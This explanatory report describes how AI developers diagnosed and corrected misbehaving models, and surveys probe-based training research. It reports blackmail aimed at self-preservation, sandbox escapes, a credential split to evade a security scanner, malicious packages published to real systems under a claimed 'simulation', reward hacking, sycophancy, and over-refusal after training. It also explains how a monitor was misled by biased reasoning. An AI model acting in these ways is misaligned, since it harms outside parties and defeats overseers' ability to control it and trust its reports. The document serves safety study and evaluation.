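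The formula for the best probabilities under a divergence penalty shows how this could happen. With a reward of 0.6 for flattery, 1.0 for honesty and β at 0.1, the chatbot in the earlier example flattered 2.7% of the time. Suppose three changes to training each raise the reward for flattery by 0.15. Any one alone increases flattery to 11%, but all three together increase it to 71%. A developer who tested the changes separately would badly underestimate their combined effect.

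Restoring the old version removed the unwanted behaviour but did not correct the new model. For later models, OpenAI planned to train explicitly against sycophancy and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics were good. Neither account mentions examining activations or parameters. OpenAI was able to reach a plausible diagnosis because it knew what it had changed in training.

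The two accounts contain plans for retraining but no results. OpenAI's later figures cover emotional dependence, a related fault, and do not measure how often a later model praises a bad business plan.

### Claude's blackmail in simulated scenarios

Anthropic found Claude's blackmail before users could encounter it. Claude 4 was the first model family that the company assessed for misconduct during training, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) was its first to include a detailed assessment of this kind. In the scenario with the engineer and his affair, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose him. Anthropic later reported a rate of up to 96%. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that Anthropic tested 16 models and emphasised that the behaviour was not unique to its own.

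Anthropic now thinks the blackmail stemmed largely from something the model had learned in pretraining, which later training failed to discourage, rather than from later training accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the test the model reads and sends emails by itself. Anthropic suggests that in this unfamiliar situation Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction.

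Several experiments support this explanation. When researchers put a smaller model through a reduced version of the later training, its misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. The later training was therefore probably not teaching it to misbehave. In a related test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved much worse if the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, even though the researchers left the later training unchanged.

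Anthropic was more definite in a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It said it believed "the original source of the behaviour" was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiments in its research post added good stories to the training instead of removing hostile ones. They show that stories can influence a model's behaviour, but provide only indirect evidence that hostile stories caused the blackmail.

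In the first attempt at a correction, researchers wrote scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which it had not misbehaved. This had surprisingly little effect. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Training added | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
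| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the tests, but training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about 1/28 as much text. A similar correction for flattery might train the chatbot to advise people on how honest to be about a friend's business plan. Anthropic says in its summary that the advice data reduced misconduct to zero, but its detailed results imply about 1%.

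The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. To produce the data, Claude wrote a situation based on part of Anthropic's constitution, drafted a reply, and then rewrote the reply to match the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. When they instead skipped an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, the rate rose only to about 2%.

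In an experiment that started from a different model, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The figures of 96%, 65% and 22% come from different models and tests, so they are not successive stages of one correction.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on its blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence that the correction generalises, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The zero scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are therefore better evidence.

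However, these later models may have recognised the test. Anthropic chose models for its experiments that had finished pretraining before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it. Later models could have read about it, and the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 during the test contained signs that it suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic also changed its training data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards in other ways between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so the improvement cannot be credited to the ethical reasoning alone.

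A model can also stop blackmailing people without becoming trustworthy in general. Anthropic later searched other simulated workplaces and reported agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

Researchers found the correction by comparing how models behaved after different kinds of training. Separately, according to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, Anthropic's interpretability team inspected an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a pattern they called a "desperation" signal, which grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. This helps to explain the blackmail, but a developer would still need to find training that changed the behaviour. Inspection came closer to a correction when Claude Opus 4.6 gave stray answers in Russian, because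 it led researchers to the faulty training examples.

### An OpenAI model that kept trying

OpenAI's case from July 2026 involved a model built to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff noticed the model's faults during limited, monitored internal use, after the company's existing tests had missed them.

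In one task, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark required submissions on the code-sharing website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to isolate it from outside systems, then submitted its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point.

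In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. The model wrote explicitly that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so OpenAI could establish what had happened by reading the model's comments and written reasoning. OpenAI's account does not mention examining activations.

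OpenAI attributes the new failures to the model's persistence, which gives it more chances to find a way around a restriction. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The company paused access, wrote tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to keep track of its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

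OpenAI tested the new safeguards by repeating a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. The low rating is reasonable only if severity means the damage done rather than what the model tried to do.

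The test measured how often the monitor caught misconduct, so it doesn't show how much the extra training reduced misconduct. OpenAI says the training kept the model aligned through longer runs, but gives no figures. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that it used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said that many tasks involving its Astra models would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. According to Fortune (2026), its new tools alert security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pause the activity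 if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Such measures can stop a model from doing damage without changing its inclinations.

### Faulty tasks in Claude's training

Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their models' misconduct. Each environment consists of a task, its tools and its grader. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several attempts to correct the environments.

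In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding large numbers of disclaimers. Anthropic thought the notes came from other tasks whose prompts did mention a reviewer. It discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the habits appeared, and changed the training environments to prevent the model from learning these habits again.

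Anthropic's correction resembles OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, but Anthropic caught the fault during training and then continued from the earlier checkpoint with different tasks. A developer could do the same with a chatbot that began, halfway through training, to praise every business plan, but would have to notice the change soon, since each further day of training makes going back more expensive.

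By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and tasks that allowed cheating, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

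The third interruption came in August, when Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company said it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most training had resumed by the end of the month, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

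The simulated attacks by Hacker Opus show that faulty environments can produce serious misconduct. Anthropic did not train otherwise identical models with and without the faulty environments, so the attacks do not show how much the April clean-up improved any particular model.

### Claude's unauthorised break-ins

The August pause followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Prompted by reports of a similar incident at OpenAI, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. After finding that its first search had missed some transcripts, it widened the search to roughly 481 million. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

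Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to break into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Claude published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation.

Anthropic first accepted this explanation and reported in July that the incidents looked more like operational failures than faults in the models, but it changed its view after later tests. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% of them as real.

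The researchers then edited the transcript just before Claude committed to its plan and let it continue. With stronger evidence that the site was real, the share of replies acknowledging this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but Claude still went ahead in about 45% of cases, much as before. It abandoned this route completely only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

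Reminding Claude which systems were in scope also worked, but not for long. It stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. OpenAI had seen a similar weakness in its models' memory for instructions over long runs.

The researchers also examined activations to find out whether Claude privately doubted its claims. In 234 actions, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. In 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder produced explanations indicating that the environment was real, although the text expressed no such doubt. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Signs of words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Claude described the environment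 as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

Anthropic says these results are inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggest that Claude's statements did not match its internal state. For Claude's answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder sometimes produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing", but these may just describe an answer that argued for continuing. Editing the transcripts gave clearer evidence because it directly tested what would make Claude stop.

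Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards finishing its task and that the model had been reckless about the consequences. Anthropic looked for the source of the bias in training and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2–4% of training episodes for recent models but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which may explain some of the improvement in newer models.

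The company then tested eight models in two simulations. In one, it gave each model an exercise that could not be solved without leaving the permitted systems, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action. In the other, it counted attempts to escape a sandbox during ordinary programming work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
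| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 on severely harmful actions, so most of the apparent improvement on that test comes from comparing them with an unusually bad model. The fall in attempts to leave the sandbox is more convincing because it continues across several models.

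None of this improvement came from a correction aimed at biased reasoning, which Anthropic had not been tracking closely until it analysed the incidents. Anthropic suspects that removing tasks that allowed cheating mainly explains the differences in sandbox escapes, but has not confirmed this. The new models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse than the table indicates.

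Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that check for it. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning together with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident, because the claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### Checks by other organisations

Anthropic changed its view of the break-ins, which shows that a developer's first account of a fault may be unreliable even when the developer has full access to the model and reports openly. Competitors can do some of the checking. In 2025, Anthropic ran its own misconduct tests on four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, while OpenAI tested Claude. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. Both tested the models through APIs rather than the finished chatbots, so the results do not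 reflect the system prompts and other safeguards that ChatGPT users encounter.

An outside organisation can also examine the evidence behind a developer's explanation. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, has agreed to investigate the four break-ins for an initial eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. This access could let METR examine the training changes that Anthropic thinks made its newer models safer.

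## Experiments that use internal measurements in training

Anthropic inspected Claude's activations to explain its stray Russian answers, but researchers can also combine inspection and training in a single procedure. A probe takes the model's activations as input during training, and its output changes the reward or the parameter update to correct the model's behaviour.

For the umbrella shop, a developer could train a probe to recognise insincere praise in the chatbot's activations, then lower the reward for every reply with a high probe reading. This might catch subtle flattery that a grader reading only the text would miss. However, training against a probe can make it stop tracking what it measured.

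### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims usually requires a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every answer in reinforcement learning. They therefore did the checking once and trained probes to predict the results.

The researchers began with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, on subjects such as history, law and medicine. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, wrote the answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or false. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the words that make up a claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. Given a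 random false claim and a random supported one, the second probe rated the false one higher 94% of the time.

When this probe flags a claim, Gemma reviews it in a separate context and keeps, withdraws or corrects it. In one example that the researchers selected, the model had credited the baseball player Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles and corrected the number to seven. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, estimate whether a withdrawal or correction resolves the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings of how legible and relevant the text is, so an illegible correction earns little. The two reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the correction, so the model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text.

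After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues tested the result on 999 questions that they had kept out of training. With all the probes running, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. They divide this figure into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
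| Corrections and withdrawals resolve the errors they address | 13 |

Without the probes, the trained model keeps only the first part of the reduction. For every 1,000 false claims by the original model, the trained model alone would make about 900, and the full system would leave about 420. The original Gemma, with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, reduced false claims by about 31%. Reinforcement learning and choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections therefore account for slightly less than half of the total reduction.

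The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so saying less does not explain its reduction in errors either. The more serious weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final test. If Gemini regularly accepts some kind of false claim, the probes would learn the same error, and the test would not reveal it. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

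Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. When they asked Gemma to grade its own corrections and used its grades to choose the best of 256, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with the probes. As in the medical experiment with missed hazards, the activations contained information that the model's written answers did not reflect, but here the researchers found a way to use it. They suggest that a model may fail to use such information because ordinary training rewards confident answers, or because the part of the network that makes the check has little influence on what the model writes.

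### A puzzle with a forbidden answer file

The reward in the hallucination experiment did not favour false claims. A later Goodfire paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a harder case in which the ordinary reward encourages the unwanted behaviour.

One experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives a range that contains the target, and includes an instruction not to open a file that contains the exact number. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so the model can also do well without opening the file by learning this pattern. A correct solution on attempt n earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second. A failure earns 0. Opening the file carries no penalty, so a model that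 opens it can still get the full reward.

To discourage peeking, the researchers found a direction in activation space that separates forbidden actions from permitted ones. As the model worked on a puzzle, they measured how far its activations extended along this direction at each token, and kept the highest reading, M. They compared 32 runs of the same puzzle and changed the reward as follows:

s = (M − average M) / (standard deviation of M)

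r′ = r − λ × s

Here r is the ordinary reward, r′ is the shaped reward, s measures how much a run resembles forbidden behaviour compared with the other 31 runs, and λ sets the strength of the correction, normally 0.4. Suppose two runs both solve the puzzle at the first attempt, so r is 1 for each. The first run peeked, and its reading is two standard deviations above the average (s = 2), so its shaped reward is 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. The second run was honest, and its reading is half a standard deviation below the average (s = −0.5), so its shaped reward is 1.2 and training favours the honest run.

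Because s averages zero across the 32 runs, this correction cannot lower every reward at once. The researchers also reduce λ when the ordinary rewards in a group vary less than they did at the start of training. If all 32 runs peeked and succeeded immediately, their rewards would be identical and λ would be zero. The correction therefore has to work before every run peeks.

In these experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the peeking rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. With the chosen directions, peeking almost vanished within about ten updates, and the model eventually solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. A random direction gave the same result as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the rewards.

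The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with another forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on the arithmetic puzzle | Peeking at chess | Honest solutions at chess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Shaped reward, score from the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
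| Shaped reward, score from a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

A rate of 0.004 is about two puzzles out of 512. This is strong evidence that the correction generalised to another subject, but the cheating took the same form in both tasks, which each offered a file that the model was not allowed to open. The model is also small, and the largest one that the researchers trained in the paper has 32 billion parameters. The researchers did not compare their method with a simple penalty for opening the file, which a program could detect from the computer's records. They did try removing attempts in which the model opened the file, but this prevented cheating in only one of three training runs.

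In their experiments on harmful requests, the reward consisted only of the internal score and a penalty for changing the model too much. Training reduced the harmfulness scores of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, from about 0.7 out of 1 to 0.01 on one benchmark. But the trained models also refused 14–20% of harmless requests. With longer training, the models over-optimised the internal measurement, and their answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores. A chatbot rewarded only for low readings on a flattery probe might similarly learn to discourage everyone who mentioned a business.

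### Changing activations during fine-tuning

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and alter the model's activations during training, as two methods from 2025 do in fine-tuning. Both methods start with a direction for an unwanted concept, such as the one for agreement that Yang and colleagues found by comparing replies.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. In preventative steering, the developer adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning, so an activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the amount. This can stop the parameters from learning the trait. Suppose that producing the flattering replies in the training data requires a reading of 3 along the flattery direction, and the model's reading is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the parameters to raise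 the reading by 2. If the developer adds the 2 instead, fine-tuning does not need to change the parameters in this respect, and the reading returns to 1 when the developer stops adding it. Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea through an instruction in the prompt.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Helena Casademunt and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, removes the direction instead. If v has length 1, the activation h becomes h − (v·h)v, where v·h is the reading along v. With v = (1, 0), for example, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The model then has to learn from its examples without using the concept. A developer fine-tuning a model on insecure code might remove a direction for malice, so that the model learns the code without the general misconduct. This resembles the weight edit that weakens a direction, but the removal stops when training ends.

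*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, describes both methods as promising for supervised fine-tuning. Both require a direction that represents the right concept, and a developer will not have one ready for a trait they do not expect the model to learn.

Fel and colleagues tested preventative steering on a kind of sycophancy that is particularly hard to remove from training data. During preference training, OLMo 3 becomes more likely to give up a factual answer when a user objects. Yet a language model acting as judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training examples, and more often in the rejected replies than in the chosen ones. The size of the effect depends on the test, since preference training added only four points to the same model's sycophancy on Yang and colleagues' advice test.

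This is probably because most of the chosen replies came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and most of the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo may learn to be more like the larger model in general, including its sycophancy, even though hardly any individual pair shows the difference in sycophancy.

Methods that assess examples one at a time have little to detect in such data. When Fel and colleagues removed 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe had flagged, sycophancy fell only slightly. Inoculation prompting and lowering the reward for suspicious examples did no better than making the model learn less from all the data. Scores from a model's activations had nearly eliminated peeking, but a similar approach failed here.

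A different penalty worked. It measures how much the model's preference for the chosen reply depends on sycophancy:

penalty = λ × (g × a)²

Here a is how far the activations extend along the sycophancy direction, and g is how quickly the model's preference changes as they move further along it. If a is 2 and g is 0.3, the penalty is 0.36λ. If the preference does not depend on the direction, g is zero and so is the penalty, even if the model represents sycophancy clearly. Training could thus discourage the chatbot from preferring a reply because it flatters the owner of the umbrella shop, while leaving it able to recognise the flattery.

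With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 stayed about as sycophantic as before preference training and kept nearly all of the gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering gave moderate results. However, the penalty worked with only one of the several formulas that the researchers tried for measuring the dependence. The test covered only factual questions, not advice.

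### Penalties and screening compared

Probe penalties gave much less protection in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). This study extends *Steering RL Training*, which Engels and Nanda had advised. The disagreement between the two studies is informative because both use the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and give it the same way to cheat.

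The model solves difficult programming problems. A function called run\_tests() checks its solutions, but the model can cheat by defining its own function with that name, which replaces the real one. The original model does this in 0.09% of answers. Cheating usually becomes the dominant behaviour within 80–100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the trained model cheats on about 79% of test problems.

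Both studies used monitors, including probes and language models acting as judges, to detect cheating. When a monitor flags an answer, the developer can either subtract a penalty from the answer's reward or screen the answer out of the update. Screening avoids rewarding a detected cheat, but a penalty also trains the model to do something else.

In *Steering RL Training*, penalties prevented cheating better than screening did. A probe penalty stopped it in all three training runs, while screening failed in one of three runs with the same probe and in two of three with a judge. But when the monitors were equally accurate, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems, because wrongly penalising good code discourages models from writing it. Wong and colleagues then found that most runs still ended in cheating with simple penalties from either a probe or a judge,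 though the designs differ in several ways.

| | *Steering RL Training* | Wong and colleagues | Fel and colleagues (puzzle) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters in the model | 4 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
| Training runs per method | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Source of the probe's training examples | The same coding task | Other tasks | The same puzzle, or other programming tasks |
| Result of using the probe's score against cheating | No run cheated | Most runs cheated | Peeking almost vanished |

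Three runs are too few to show that a method is reliable. A penalty that failed half the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in eight. Wong and colleagues also trained for 400 steps instead of 200, which gave cheating more time to appear.

The probe's training examples probably matter most. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three runs in which the model had learned to cheat. A penalty based on this probe suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. The earlier benchmark had used this kind of probe, so its success may not extend to faults that nobody has seen yet. A developer who already has examples of cheating can often repair the task instead.

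The puzzle experiment fits this explanation less well, because Fel and colleagues also succeeded with a direction taken from other programming tasks. But their puzzle had an easy honest solution, and Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduce cheating even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run cheated on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones.

In their reward scheme, a program that compiles earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. If a monitor catches 90% of cheats and the penalty is 3, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, since it succeeds about 35% of the time and the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. If the monitor caught only half of the cheats, cheating would earn 2, which is more than an honest attempt earns. On easier problems, honest attempts succeed more often and earn more, so a weaker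 monitor is enough to make cheating the worse option.

A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to this balance. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes and were right 70% or 90% of the time. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. Making a penalty stronger can help, but it can also harm the model's performance. Penalties worth half the reward for a correct answer did not prevent cheating. With penalties worth up to twice that reward, in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers.

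They applied these lessons to training a medical chatbot, a task that resembles the umbrella problem. Patients suggest a diagnosis with their question, and half of the suggestions are wrong. The model receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer but 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong, so it learns to be sycophantic. A simple probe penalty did not help. The researchers then used easier questions, made the probe flag more answers, and screened those answers out instead of penalising them. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without a reward for agreeing with mistaken patients, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. An improved judge did slightly better, with no loss of accuracy.

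The improved probe was much less successful with short biographies, where it reduced hallucinations by only nine points, compared with 86 for the improved judge. Two differences may explain why Prasad and colleagues had more success. The biography task gave extra reward for including many facts, so inventing facts could increase the model's reward, whereas Prasad and colleagues' reward did not encourage invention. The probe had also been trained on other tasks and detected only about 30% of the hallucinations that appeared during training. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on Gemma's own answers to the same kinds of question.

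### The dispute over keeping probes out of training

Some AI safety researchers call training on internal measurements "the most forbidden technique", mainly because they think developers need a check that training has not influenced. After a developer trains a model on its answers, a probe for dishonesty can still provide separate evidence about whether the model is honest, but a low reading is weaker evidence of honesty if the developer has also trained the model to lower it.

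In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues for research on training with internal measurements. He points out that some goals are hard to specify from behaviour alone, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reasons, or not to behave well only because it recognises a test. He thinks all training optimises imperfect proxies for what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether activations are a worse proxy than answers.

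He also thinks an intervention does not have to withstand every pressure. Training tends to find the easiest way to improve the score, so if the model has a good alternative to the unwanted behaviour, the intervention only has to make that alternative easier. The results with easy puzzles and programming problems support this. Nanda is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe during training, which might produce models that are hard to probe at all. He does not claim that using such methods in the most advanced models would be beneficial overall. The less favourable results on penalties come from a study he co-wrote.

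One reply to Nanda's post objects that a developer who trains on answers can check the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can check its activations, but one who trains on activations has no deeper level left to check. Nanda responds that activations can be measured in many ways, and that one can fail without all of them failing. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* similarly proposes using one set of techniques for training and a different set for testing.

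Fel and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In the puzzle experiment, the original probe identified forbidden actions with 98% accuracy before training. After training that used the probe's score only as a reward, its accuracy fell to 87–90%, while a newly trained probe reached 97–98%. But the new probe needed labelled examples of the behaviour, which a developer checking for an unknown fault would not have.

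Nanda also doubts that internal measurements are good enough yet to be worth protecting. He does not trust any existing lie detector. He says Anthropic has only recently begun to mention interpretability in its models' safety reports, and he considers its uses there experimental. These doubts weaken the case against training on internal measurements now, but the critics also want to preserve the measurements' future value.

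The other objection is that companies will get the burden of proof the wrong way round. According to the same reply, they will use any technique that appears to solve reward hacking unless somebody has shown that it damages their checks. Nanda expects that adding probes to leading companies' training systems would be too much trouble unless the benefit were large, but another commenter estimates that the changes would take a few days. Goodfire, which ran the most favourable experiments, has a commercial interest in such methods, although Nanda does not believe that its main plan is to sell them to the leading companies.

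Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, use their probes only while the model is running, not in training. They measure Qwen3.5-27B's activations along a direction associated with cheating as it works on programming tasks. If the reading exceeds a limit, they adjust the activations to lower it to that limit, and otherwise they leave the activations alone. They report much less cheating with little loss of ability. This method does not train the model against the probe, but it also leaves the parameters unchanged, so the cheating returns whenever somebody runs the model without the limit.
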